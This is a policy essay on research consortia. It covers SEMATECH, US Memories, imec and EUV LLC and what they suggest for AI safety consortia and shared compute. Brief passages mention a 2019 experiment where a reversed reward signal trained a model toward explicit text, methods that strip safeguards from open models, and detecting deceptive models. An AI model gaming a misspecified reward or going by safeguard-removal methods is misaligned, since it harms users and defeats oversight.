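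Some consortia did much better than others. Those whose members worked on similar technology produced more patents, and so did those that concentrated on basic research. Those whose members sold competing products did somewhat worse, but this effect disappeared in some tests. Budget size made little measurable difference. The researchers suggest that a consortium's design matters more than its funding, though they had only rough figures for how much each firm spent and when.

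Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997) found in *Japanese Research Consortia* that companies that joined Japanese consortia often spent more on research and got more out of it. The result for SEMATECH's members was the opposite. The Japanese government often brought together companies that had different strengths and were not direct rivals, so joint work may have opened up new projects for each of them. SEMATECH's members had similar factories and much more to gain from not repeating each other's work.

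### What revived the American chip industry

American companies regained the lead in world chip sales from Japan around 1993. SEMATECH has often received some of the credit, but several other developments in the same years may also have contributed.

The dollar lost roughly half its value against the yen between early 1985 and 1988, which made American chips cheaper abroad. The fall also raised the dollar value of Japanese companies' sales at home, so Japan's market share at first looked larger in the usual statistics.

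In 1986 the United States and Japan signed a trade agreement that aimed to stop Japanese firms selling chips abroad below cost and to open Japan's market. Prices of memory chips rose, which helped the few American companies that still made them. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market grew from under a tenth to about a fifth by the end of 1992.

Intel had meanwhile given up on the main type of memory chip and concentrated on microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. As personal computers spread, microprocessors' growing part of the market would by itself have raised the American share. For example, if the market consisted only of memory chips and microprocessors, American companies might sell 20 percent of the memory and 80 percent of the processors. If processors then grew from 20 to 40 percent of all sales, the American share would rise from 32 to 44 percent without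 any company getting better at making chips.

Japan's problems came later. Its stock and property markets began to collapse in 1990 and 1991, and the large electronics groups that owned its chip businesses had less to invest. Meanwhile, Korean companies, led by Samsung, were building memory plants and taking customers from the Japanese. By 1995, three Korean firms were among the world's 12 largest makers of integrated circuits, according to Ham and colleagues. Japan lost part of its market share to them rather than to the United States.

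The timing is evidence against SEMATECH as the main cause of the recovery. American chipmakers' profits began to recover in 1988, when the consortium had barely started operating and its first redesigned machines were still years away. Irwin and Klenow thought the dollar's exchange rate, the trade agreement and the move to microprocessors might explain most of the turnaround.

The case that SEMATECH helped is stronger for manufacturing equipment, where it spent much of its money. Moore pointed out that American equipment makers' market share began to recover at about the time SEMATECH's supplier projects were getting under way. Executives at member companies also said they had begun buying more American machines. But Flamm and Wang found no clear sign that suppliers working closely with SEMATECH had increased their research. The consortium probably helped some American suppliers survive and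 improve, but the evidence does not support the popular story that it rescued the chip industry.

### What a better test would need

A fair test of SEMATECH's effect would compare its members with similar companies that had not joined, but there were few. The members reportedly accounted for at least three-quarters of American chip sales, and most nonmembers were smaller and made different products. The members had also chosen to join, so they may have differed from nonmembers in ways that don't appear in company accounts.

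Comparing members with non-members also misses any benefits of the consortium's work that spread to both. If SEMATECH helped a supplier build a better etching machine and every chipmaker bought it, members and non-members would improve equally, and a study of the difference between them would show no effect.

Comparing types of machine might work better than comparing companies, because it would count gains to non-members. A researcher could track how reliability, price and market share changed for the types where SEMATECH funded an American supplier and for those where it did not. But SEMATECH tended to choose areas where American suppliers were in trouble, so its projects might look less successful than they were. The best comparison would be with projects it nearly funded.

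### How the knowledge spread

Engineers returning to their companies from SEMATECH brought back much of what was learned there. In a 1991 GAO survey, several executives of member companies said that technology spread most easily through "people-to-people interaction". An engineer who has spent a year in Austin knows what failed and whom to call, as well as the successful methods that a report can describe. Moore recalled that companies discovered they were all working on essentially the same problems, and could then avoid repeating some of each other's failures.

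Companies that took no part in the research could still benefit from it by buying better tools. SEMATECH at first gave its members a year's head start on the equipment it supported, but it relaxed this rule in 1991, and suppliers were free to sell to foreign firms. Horrigan, whose 1996 dissertation Flamm and Wang summarise, studied how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Companies outside the consortium seemed to gain somewhat. Among members, firms that made computers as well as chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained most clearly. Specialist chipmakers such as Intel gained little, perhaps because investors expected competition to make them pass the savings on to their customers.

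Technical standards spread knowledge differently, by making everyone's equipment compatible. In the mid-1990s chipmakers were preparing to move from 200-millimetre silicon wafers to 300-millimetre ones. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of size and found that being first cost more than it was worth. Developing equipment for the new size would require more than $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for the previous change. Two consortia, a SEMATECH offshoot and a Japanese group, therefore agreed on standards in advance. Manufacturers had used ten systems for carrying 200-millimetre wafers around their factories, and the consortia agreed to accept only two for the new size. Chipmakers outside both consortia could then buy compatible machines too.

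That project also brought in foreign companies. The SEMATECH offshoot began with 13 members, including three from Europe, three from South Korea and one, TSMC, from Taiwan. TSMC was then the smallest of the 13 by sales. Its later rise had many other causes, but its membership shows how far the project had moved from SEMATECH's original purpose of strengthening American firms. Some in Washington objected that foreigners would benefit from research that American taxpayers had funded, so SEMATECH required foreign members to get written permission before using unpublished data from the years of federal support.

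Such rules could control documents more easily than machines or people. EUV lithography also ended up with a foreign firm, ASML. The idea of a chip consortium spread too. Japan's VLSI project helped inspire the American SEMATECH, which in turn influenced a new set of Japanese consortia in the 1990s.

### New links between firms

SEMATECH may also have made companies more willing to work together outside it. In *Government as Network Catalyst* (2019), Whetsell, Siciliano and colleagues mapped alliances among chip firms worldwide from 1987 to 1999, counting agreements to develop products together, exchange licences, market each other's goods or invest in one another. Their main data covered 451 organisations. They estimated whether SEMATECH members formed more alliances than other firms, allowing for nationality and for the tendency of well-connected firms to attract more partners.

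| Years | Estimated effect of membership | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1990 | 1.26 | below 0.001 |
| 1991–1993 | 0.83 | 0.018 |
| 1993–1995 | −0.69 | 0.066 |
| 1995–1997 | −0.60 | 0.066 |
| 1997–1999 | 0.29 | 0.399 |

A positive estimate means that members formed more alliances than comparable firms. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if membership made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Whetsell and colleagues used a different method for the first period, so the size of that estimate cannot be compared with the sizes of the others. The first-period estimate means that the odds of an alliance were about three and a half times as high when one of the two firms was a member.

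Consortium members formed more alliances than non-members until 1993, though it is unclear whether the extra alliances were with each other. After that, the difference disappeared. Whetsell and colleagues describe the negative result for 1995 to 1997 as significant, but it misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Members may have had all the partners they could use by then.

The estimate for 1987 to 1990 is less impressive than it looks because it did not allow for company size. SEMATECH's members were some of the largest companies in the country, and large companies attract partners anyway. The estimate for 1991 to 1993 did allow for size and was still positive, so it is the best evidence in the study. But an agreement to market another company's chips need not pass on any technical knowledge, and the researchers claim only an association. They also warn that the consortium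 model may not suit high-risk activities, where a government needs to keep more distance from the companies it regulates.

### When AI research spreads

The chip studies suggest that a safety consortium among frontier developers could work, but not that it would have a large effect. The developers use very similar technology, and much safety research is basic. Both conditions were associated with better results in Japan. However, the developers sell competing products to the same customers.

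Spending would be an even worse measure of success for a safety consortium than it was for chip consortia. If developers joined and then cut their own safety teams, they might be avoiding duplication or using the consortium as an excuse. Duplication is also more valuable in safety than in chip research. If five developers each have a 70 percent chance of noticing a flaw that affects all their models, and they look independently, the chance that all five miss it is about one in 400. If they rely on a single shared test no better than one of their own, the chance is 30 percent. A better-funded shared test would catch more, but all five would still miss the same flaws.

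Diffusion was partly a drawback for SEMATECH's members, because a competitor that got the same machine could catch up with them, but with safety methods it is usually the aim. If one developer finds a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, everyone is safer if small companies and foreign rivals adopt it too. The best way to spread it would be as a cheap tool that anyone can use, with no membership rule based on nationality. But when everyone benefits, each developer is tempted to let somebody else pay, so a safety consortium would have a stronger case for compulsory dues or public money than SEMATECH had.

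The spread of research is a hazard when it makes a model better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to design a biological weapon. Chipmaking knowledge spread slowly enough to give governments time to react. A stolen recipe was of little use without a factory, and even experienced engineers found many steps hard to reproduce in a different plant. Some AI methods can spread as a short program, and who can use them then depends on how much compute they need. A better way to train frontier models helps only the few organisations with huge clusters, but a method for removing the safeguards from a freely available model may need only a handful of chips.

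Some research makes models both safer and more powerful. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula, and they used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

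The method proved very valuable commercially. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with it to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Later that year the company used the method to build ChatGPT, whose success set off a race among its competitors. The method does not inherently favour good behaviour. In a 2019 experiment at OpenAI, a programming error reversed the scores, so that training rewarded what people disliked most. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text while the researchers were asleep.

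Whether publishing the method was a mistake depends on what would have happened otherwise. Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper, has argued that developers would soon have found another way to make chatbots useful, and that the work was a necessary step towards harder safety problems. Critics think it brought money and talent into AI years before safety researchers were ready. Christiano's point about timing is plausible because the commercial incentive was strong, but it can't be tested.

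The safe and dangerous uses of some other research are easier to separate. For example, a consortium that discovered a new way to get past models' safeguards could give developers the fix before publishing the attack.

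## Pooling expensive capacity, from memory plants to AI compute

Chipmakers were able to share research partly because any number of firms can use the same result at once. In 1989 seven American companies tried to share the output of memory-chip plants, where each chip can go to only one buyer, and the venture collapsed within seven months. Competing chipmakers have worked together in one research plant at Belgium's imec for decades. AI developers could divide pooled compute among themselves, like the memory chips, or use it for shared research, as at imec. The incentives to join and to cheat would be very different in each case.

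### US Memories

The chips were DRAMs, which hold the data a computer is working on. Most American makers had left the business in the mid-1980s after a price war with Japanese companies. When DRAMs ran short later in the decade, some American computer makers had to delay products or cut production, and the prices of some computers rose 15 percent, according to a National Academies Press volume. Several of the Japanese suppliers, including NEC and Fujitsu, also sold computers. AI developers that rent compute from a competitor are in a similar position.

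Pierre Lamond, an investor, had already tried to raise money for an American memory plant during the shortage. He approached Apple, Sun, Compaq and another computer maker, and later complained that buyers were "not willing to put their money where their mouth is" (the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Make Memory Chips in U.S. Fails*).

US Memories was a larger attempt with stronger backers. IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard, Intel, AMD, National Semiconductor and LSI Logic announced it in June 1989, and Sanford Kane left IBM after 27 years to run it. *Transpacific and Transatlantic Alliances Emerge in Chip Industry* (Kumagai, 1990) describes a plan to build four plants for the new 4-megabit DRAM, with the first producing chips in 1991. IBM would license its technology to the venture. Members would invest $500 million, and US Memories would borrow another $500 million.

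Companies that used chips would hold 70 percent of the shares and chipmakers 30 percent, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. The users would receive chips in proportion to their investment and promise to buy a minimum number. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip Consortium Escalates Global Industrial Race* (1989) reports that each founder put up only $50,000 at first, for a total of $350,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the equity that Kane needed.

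The purchase commitments were meant to assure investors and lenders that the plants would not run far below capacity. But they moved the risk of falling prices to the buyers. A personal computer of the time used about 150 memory chips. If US Memories charged $2 a chip more than the open market, a member would spend $300 more on each computer than a competitor that had stayed out. In a shortage, the same contract would have let members pay less than the market price.

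The shortage was over by the time Kane went looking for partners. The price of a one-megabit DRAM had fallen from $40 to $14 in the year to June 1989. Apple and Sun refused to join. Herbert Fusfeld, who directed a centre for science and technology policy at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, told Kumagai that members would have committed themselves to a supplier that might be neither the best nor the cheapest. Companies that stayed out also stood to gain if the plants succeeded, because the extra chips would have lowered prices for every buyer.

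Kane cut the equity target to $300 million and still could not reach it (Tech Monitor). Antitrust was also a worry, since Congress did not extend its protection for joint research to joint production until 1993. But Time's *No Thanks, No Memories* blamed the chip glut for driving investors away. Kane declared the venture dead on 15 January 1990. Within ten days, Intel had agreed to sell memory chips made by a Japanese company, and IBM had agreed to develop a later generation with Siemens of Germany. Both said they would have made these deals anyway. The strongest members had other ways to get what they wanted, so US Memories could not count on them when market conditions changed.

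### What imec's partners share

imec is a non-profit research institute in Leuven. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all take part in its research, and engineers from competing companies work side by side in its cleanrooms. It develops manufacturing methods that are usually three to eight years from the market and does not sell chips in competition with its partners. Leten, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues (2013), in *IP Models to Orchestrate Innovation Ecosystems*, argue that companies discuss their technical plans more openly with imec for that reason. Two of the five researchers worked there, so they had inside knowledge and also an interest in the model's reputation.

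A company joins one research programme at a time. It signs its own contract with imec, pays an entrance fee and then a yearly fee, and may send engineers to Leuven. The contract settles in advance who will own and use each kind of result:

| imec's label | Who does the work | Who owns the result | Who else may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | imec's researchers | imec | Partners in the programme, under licence |
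| R1 | imec's researchers with engineers from one or more partners | imec and those partners | Other partners, under licence, as far as their contracts allow |
| R1* | The same as for R1 | The same as for R1 | Only some partners, often excluding the owner's competitors |
| R2 | imec's researchers, on a project that one partner orders and pays for in full | That partner | Nobody |

In one imec programme on insulating materials for chips, several competing equipment makers each brought a different material. Every partner learned how such materials behave in general (R1), but imec told only the company that owned a material how well it had performed (R1*). Members shared most of the cost of the science this way and could still leave with different products. SEMATECH's first plan had no similar way to keep some results private, which is partly why its members told their engineers to say so little.

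imec has become much larger since Leten and colleagues studied it. It now has more than 600 industry partners and 6,600 people, according to imec. Its operating income in 2025 was €1.217 billion, about 70 percent of it from sales and research fees, as imec's *Annual and sustainability report 2025* (2026) sets out. The basic and earmarked grant from Flanders was €160 million. All public support that imec counted as income came to €317 million, or 26 percent of the total. Leten and colleagues put the public share at 15 percent in 2011, down from more than 90 percent at the start, so governments may be paying for a larger part again, although the two figures may not count the same things. Some of the new money is for a pilot line that will add almost 100 machines, including ASML's newest EUV scanner.

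An AI safety institute could copy these contracts. It would write general tests and license them to every member, develop monitoring methods with members' engineers, and sell private tests of unreleased models. If it found a weakness in one developer's model, it would tell only that developer. This rule would need an exception for flaws that endanger the public, since a way around one model's safeguards may work on other models.

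The institute would also have less time than imec before its research became commercially valuable. A new way to build a transistor takes years to reach a product, but a developer can put a new training method into its next model within months.

### Shared results and private hours

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Memory chips and GPU hours are rival. A research result is non-rival, because a second company can use it without taking anything from the first.

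imec's machines are just as rival as a GPU. An etching machine that is processing one company's wafers cannot process another's. What its partners mostly pay for, however, is the knowledge that comes out of the experiment. One programme, on stacking chips in three dimensions, had 34 industrial partners. If each of them paid for one hour of machine time and they ran a joint experiment, every partner would get the results of 34 hours. If they took turns running private experiments, every partner would get the results of one.

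The same cluster could therefore resemble either imec or US Memories, depending on how it is used. Every developer can benefit from time spent testing whether a monitoring method catches deceptive models, but when one developer uses the cluster to train its next product, the others lose that time and gain nothing from the work.

Developers still have some reasons to pool GPU hours for private use. Three developers that each set aside 10,000 GPUs could take turns with all 30,000 and run experiments that none could run alone. They could also lend each other spare capacity if their busy periods came at different times. But GPUs in three companies' data centres are hard to link into one machine, so a scattered pool would suit many small tests better than one large training run. And in a general chip shortage, nobody would have spare capacity to lend.

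A trained model is unusual because training uses up compute, but every member can have a copy of the weights afterwards. Three developers that each planned a $10 billion training run could save $20 billion between them by sharing one run, though they would then own the same product. They would go back to competing for GPUs to run the model for customers, since compute used by one developer is unavailable to the others.

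### Existing pools

The compute pools that exist or have funding in 2026 mostly serve researchers who don't work for frontier developers. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* offers free time on 80 A100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, for machine learning safety research. That is enough to study existing models of moderate size, but frontier developers use clusters at least a thousand times larger.

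Nvidia made a bigger offer in October. British safety researchers will receive computing capacity worth about $50 million a year for five years, through British cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, $50 million buys nearly 17 million hours, or about 1,900 GPUs running all year. The researchers bear some of the price risk, because a pledge in dollars buys less computing if rents rise.

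A public research cloud is a broader kind of pool, in which a government pays for the computers and scientists in any field apply for time on them. The US National Science Foundation began piloting one, the National AI Research Resource, in 2024. Britain's equivalent includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The European Union already shares supercomputers among its members through EuroHPC, and imec coordinates Belgium's access point to its AI machines. In July the EU invited bids for seven much larger sites, as Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports.

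Taxpayers fund these clouds, so users have no dues to underpay. Users compete for computing time instead, and safety projects compete with drug research and climate modeling. A public cloud helps universities and small companies that could never rent a large cluster, but it has little influence over a frontier developer that already has far more compute of its own.

The newest European pool is closer to a joint laboratory. On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), an announcement from the French president's office. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start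 in the second quarter of 2027. The initiative aims partly to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers.

The laboratory would get 100 million GPU-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French press report. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running all year. If they were H100s, a common Nvidia chip, running at 40 percent of their top speed, they could do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ calculations a year, roughly seven times the usual estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. This would support a serious research programme, but it would be too little to match the largest American developers by copying their methods. The laboratory plans to look for new kinds of AI instead.

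### A joint frontier project

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a far larger partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The United States, allied democracies and the main Western AI and chip companies would pay for giant clusters and train frontier models on them together.

People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Particle accelerators became too expensive for single universities and then for small countries, so European governments built them jointly. Belfield expected AI to go the same way. Developers used about 10,000 times more compute to train GPT-4 than GPT-2, and another such jump by 2030 would mean a training run of about 10²⁹ calculations. That run would need tens of millions of H100-class chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. The new European laboratory's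 reported compute would complete less than one five-hundredth of those calculations in a year.

The cost argument for pooling compute has weakened since 2024. The largest technology companies together now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so lack of money alone is unlikely to make them start a joint project.

Belfield also points out a flaw in the comparison with CERN. CERN's physics has few military uses, so geopolitical rivals can work on it together. Frontier AI has many military uses, and a spy who stole the model would have most of what the project had paid for. Belfield therefore rules out a joint project between the United States and China and prefers the F-35 fighter jet programme as a template. The US leads that programme, and allies fall into three tiers according to how much they pay. A country's tier affects how much technology it receives, which contracts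 its companies may bid for and how early it gets aircraft. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Tiers make explicit who has to wait when members want the same aircraft. An AI partnership would need a similar rule for computing time once its model was finished. It would also have to settle whether Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could each sell the joint model. If they could, each would lose most of the advantage it now gets from having a better model than the others. SEMATECH's members refused to share even their manufacturing processes, to protect the same kind of advantage, even though they were losing to Japan at the time.

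### Three developers give 5 percent each

Suppose, using invented figures, that developers A, B and C together have a million GPUs of one type, and each lends 5 percent of its own to a pool. They could use the pool in three ways.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs owned | 600,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| GPUs lent to the pool | 30,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| GPUs received for private use, if they split the pool equally | 16,667 | 16,667 | 16,667 |
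| GPUs received for private use, if they split it by contribution | 30,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| GPUs producing results it can use, if the pool does joint research | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

An equal split gives some of A's compute to C, and A would be foolish to accept it without some other reward. A split by contribution gives each developer back what it lent, so the pool is useful only for taking turns at large jobs. Of these arrangements, only joint research gives each developer the benefit of more GPUs than it lent.

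Whether joint research is worth the cost depends on its value to each developer. Count a GPU in a developer's own business as worth 1 to that developer, and suppose that the same GPU doing joint safety research is worth 0.7 to each of the three. A developer's gain from the pool is then

0.7 × all GPUs in the pool − the GPUs it lent

With 50,000 GPUs in the pool, each developer receives research worth 35,000. A has given up 30,000 and comes out 5,000 ahead.

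Now suppose A quietly lends 2 percent instead of 5. It keeps 18,000 GPUs for its own business and loses research worth only 12,600, so it is 5,400 better off. B and C each lose 12,600. They have the same temptation, and if everyone gives in to it, everyone ends up worse off than if all had paid in full:

| Gain from the pool | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lend 5 percent | 5,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 |
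| A lends 2 percent, the others 5 | 10,400 | 7,400 | 17,400 | 35,200 |
| All lend 2 percent | 2,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 22,000 |

Suppose three developers pool money for research, and each dollar spent is worth *v* dollars to each of them. The pool benefits the group if 3*v* is more than 1, but a single developer gains by underpaying if *v* is less than 1. When *v* is between one-third and 1, the pool is therefore worth having, but every member is tempted to underpay. If *v* is above 1, a developer would pay for the research even if the others paid nothing.

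Members would have even more reason to hold back GPUs if they split the pool equally for private use. For each GPU that A held back, its share would shrink by only a third of a GPU, leaving it a net gain of two-thirds of a GPU, compared with three-tenths in the joint research pool.

A developer could give the pool less than it promised without openly breaking the promise, by lending old chips, offering them only when demand was low, or understating the total from which the 5 percent is calculated. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job in GPU-hours and weight different chips to make the totals comparable. They think robust audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. An error of that size in the total would change a 5 percent contribution by only 0.3 percentage points. But if auditors misjudged the purpose of 6 percent of a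 developer's computing, the error would be larger than the whole contribution. It would be easier to set the contribution as a fixed number of standard GPU-hours and have the pool's manager count them as they arrive.

A rise in the price of compute would put the pool under more strain. At $3 an hour, A's 30,000 GPUs would rent for $788 million a year. If the price doubled and each GPU became worth 2 to A's business, A would give up 60,000 to receive research still worth 35,000, so it would want to leave. Without A, the pool would have 20,000 GPUs and produce research worth 14,000 to each remaining member. B would be giving up 30,000 for that research, so it would leave next. If the price halved instead, members would give up so little by lending GPUs that none would gain by holding them back.

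This is the reverse of what happened to US Memories, whose members promised to buy chips. A promise to buy becomes a burden when prices fall. Members who lend compute are more like sellers, so rising prices make their promise a burden. A pool whose members promised to rent time on a jointly owned cluster would have the same problem as US Memories.

Paying dues in cash, as SEMATECH's members did, would protect the developers, but not the research, from a rise in prices. A yearly budget of $1.3 billion would rent 50,000 GPUs at $3 an hour but only 25,000 at $6. A cap on contributions would also help keep A in the pool. If no member had to lend more than 20,000 GPUs, A's gain at the original price would rise from 5,000 to 8,000, and B and C would still gain substantially.

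Each developer in the example could find its 5 percent by serving its customers less or by doing less research on making its models more capable. Li Gan, an economist, compares these two sources in a mathematical model (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). Taking compute from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety research more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Which option loses less value depends on how much customers would gain from having those models sooner.

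In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger starts out smaller. These numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows. A more useful finding for a pool is that promising a fixed share of compute before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside in Gan's model, unless the safety work also makes AI models more capable.

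### Who would control a joint project

A joint frontier project could give a few people control of the world's most capable AI. They might use it to spy on opponents, manipulate voters or gain a military advantage, and nobody outside would have a comparable system to detect or resist them. Competition between developers offers some protection, because customers and employees who distrust one company can go to another, and outsiders can compare what different models do.

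Belfield replies that the project should be judged against the likely alternatives, which also concentrate power. If only a few companies can afford frontier training, private executives will make decisions that affect everyone. If one government takes over, it could alarm other countries and use AI to undermine its own democracy. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and puts the allied project first on five, including legitimacy and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements and don't weigh the qualities against each other, so they don't show whether the safest design is worth pursuing if it is also the least likely to happen.

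Another reply is that several governments and companies could check each other from inside the project. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. This could stop one member from training a model in secret on the shared cluster. Members with copies of the weights and other computers to run them on could still use a finished model as they liked, so the partners would need a separate veto over its use. The smaller allies might hesitate to use a veto against the United States, which would lead the project and could shut them out of the next one.

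If other developers stayed independent, the partnership would add a competitor and concentrate power very little, but it would not end the race. Later phases of Belfield's proposal would merge the remaining projects into the partnership. That could end the race among Western companies, but it would also remove the outside competitors that might expose an abuse. The partners could keep some of that protection by letting independent evaluators publish their findings and by giving each member the right to leave with its own staff and technology.

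A pool for safety research carries much less of this risk, since the three developers in the example would keep 95 percent of their compute and go on competing. The pool could still give them power over other developers if they used it to design tests that everyone had to pass. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Smaller developers would have good reason to ask for a vote in such a body and for time on any cluster it used for testing.

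## Conditions on access to shared technology and to compute

A consortium that owns something useful can decide who gets it and what they must promise in return. Chip consortia and their government backers relied heavily on nationality rules, which excluded foreign firms whatever they offered. They also admitted some firms based on promises about where they would build factories or buy parts. The nationality rules mostly held while the consortia needed them, but the promises were harder to enforce, which matters for AI because safety commitments are also promises.

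### American firms only

SEMATECH limited full membership to American-owned chipmakers while it received federal support. A Japanese company could not join even if it made chips in California, because the consortium was meant to help American firms catch up with Japan.

In return for development contracts, suppliers also had to sell new equipment only to SEMATECH's members for the first year. Suppose a toolmaker expected to sell 15 machines a year to members and 25 to other chipmakers. It would have to delay more than half of its sales, while its Japanese competitors could sell to everyone. The members wanted these suppliers to survive, so the rule worked against their own aim until SEMATECH relaxed it.

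### How a Dutch company entered EUV LLC

The consortium that developed EUV lithography faced a harder choice, because the strongest toolmakers were all foreign. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the light chipmakers used before it, so it prints much finer patterns. Because air and glass absorb EUV light, the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with nearly perfect mirrors instead of lenses. Lasers produce the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second.

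Three American national laboratories, Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley, did much of the early work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. In the mid-1990s the Energy Department cut their funding. Intel paid to keep the researchers together, and in 1997 it formed EUV LLC with AMD and Motorola. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that the companies committed $250 million and paid all the laboratories' costs for the project. *How ASML took over the world* (Hacker) puts the consortium's spending over six years at more than $270 million. Members bought shares that gave them the first right to buy the resulting machines.

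The companies got very good terms for their money. They could use more than 100 government researchers and owned the patents and other intellectual property from the work. According to Hacker, companies in such partnerships usually get only a non-exclusive licence. The Energy Department kept the right to use the technology for defence without paying royalties. It had little bargaining power because the research teams would probably have broken up without Intel's money.

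The agreement also contained a "net U.S. benefit" clause, which required participants to use the technology to support American manufacturing. Officials had expected trouble over this. When the energy secretary announced the consortium, the first question from a reporter was how the department would stop Japanese toolmakers from profiting.

Nikon and Canon of Japan then led the world in lithography sales, but the US government would not let EUV LLC license the technology to either. The only established toolmaker in the consortium at the start was Silicon Valley Group, an American company with about 5 percent of the market. Intel doubted that it could deliver an EUV machine. ASML had about 20 percent and came from a country that both American and Japanese chipmakers regarded as neutral, so Intel pressed for its admission.

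ASML signed in June 1999. It already led a European EUV project called EUCLIDES, so it did not depend on the American programme. Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) mentions that ASML was also working on electron beams with two American companies and on ion beams with European partners. Two years earlier, a SEMATECH task force had ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors to existing lithography.

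Some American officials objected that a foreign company would take technology that taxpayers had helped to create. According to VerWey, ASML responded by promising to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, buy 55 percent of the parts for its commercial EUV machines from American suppliers, and share what it learned from EUCLIDES. Hacker describes weaker terms, with a research centre instead of a factory and a parts quota only for machines sold in the United States. That narrower quota would cover far fewer machines, because the biggest buyers turned out to be TSMC and Samsung, which do most of their manufacturing in Asia. Infineon, a German chipmaker, also gained access, over the Commerce Department's objections, by offering $10 million.

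### Which conditions held

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| The companies pay the laboratories' costs | They paid |
| No licences for Japanese toolmakers | The government held to this, although the American and Japanese research programmes exchanged some technical information in 2001 |
| ASML opens a factory or research centre in the US | Partly met. ASML acquired a Connecticut factory when it bought Silicon Valley Group in 2001. About 1,300 people now work in manufacturing there, according to ASML, and they build a major section of its newest EUV machines |
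| ASML buys 55 percent of parts from American suppliers | Nobody enforced it, according to Hacker, who reports that 80 percent of ASML's spending goes to companies in Europe and the Middle East |

The timing explains much of this. The companies had to pay before the laboratories would do the work, and the government could refuse Japanese companies a licence before any technology changed hands. But the parts quota applied only once ASML had commercial machines to sell. ASML shipped its first production system in 2013, nine years after EUV LLC shut down. By then the consortium had nothing left to withhold, and ASML relied far less on the American laboratories than Intel did on ASML.

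VerWey gives the parts quota more credit, arguing that it ensured enough American content to bring the machines under US export law. That is difficult to reconcile with Hacker's account. ASML makes its EUV light source in San Diego only because it bought Cymer, the company that developed it, for $2.5 billion, so it would have had that American content even without making a promise.

### How ASML became the only supplier

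Joining EUV LLC gave ASML a head start, and its competitors then dropped out one by one. Silicon Valley Group ran short of cash, and ASML bought it with Intel's support. The US government allowed the last American maker of lithography machines to pass into foreign ownership on the condition that ASML sell one optics business. The "net U.S. benefit" clause did not prevent the sale, although Silicon Valley Group was the one company it might have been expected to help.

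Canon had spent heavily on X-ray lithography and Nikon on electron beams, but neither method led to a commercial machine. Nikon also tried to shorten the wavelength of conventional light to 157 nanometres, which required brittle, expensive lenses. ASML kept the old wavelength and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpened the pattern. This method won ASML customers and income years before EUV worked.

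EUV meanwhile became much more expensive. In 2001 ASML and Nikon quoted $15 million to $20 million for a machine, but the one ASML delivered to Samsung in 2010 cost $120 million. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. ASML was short of money too, so in 2012 it sold shares to its three largest customers, who also paid for research. Intel committed about $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC about $1 billion each. Phones and other products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

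The former head of EUV LLC later said the ban on licensing Japanese companies was to blame for the lack of competition in EUV machines. The ban probably contributed, but it did not stop Nikon from learning to build them. In 2007 Nikon announced that it would ship two early machines, one of them to Intel. Intel had bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to keep the company interested in EUV. Even with a licence, a second supplier would have found the cost and repeated delays of EUV development hard to bear.

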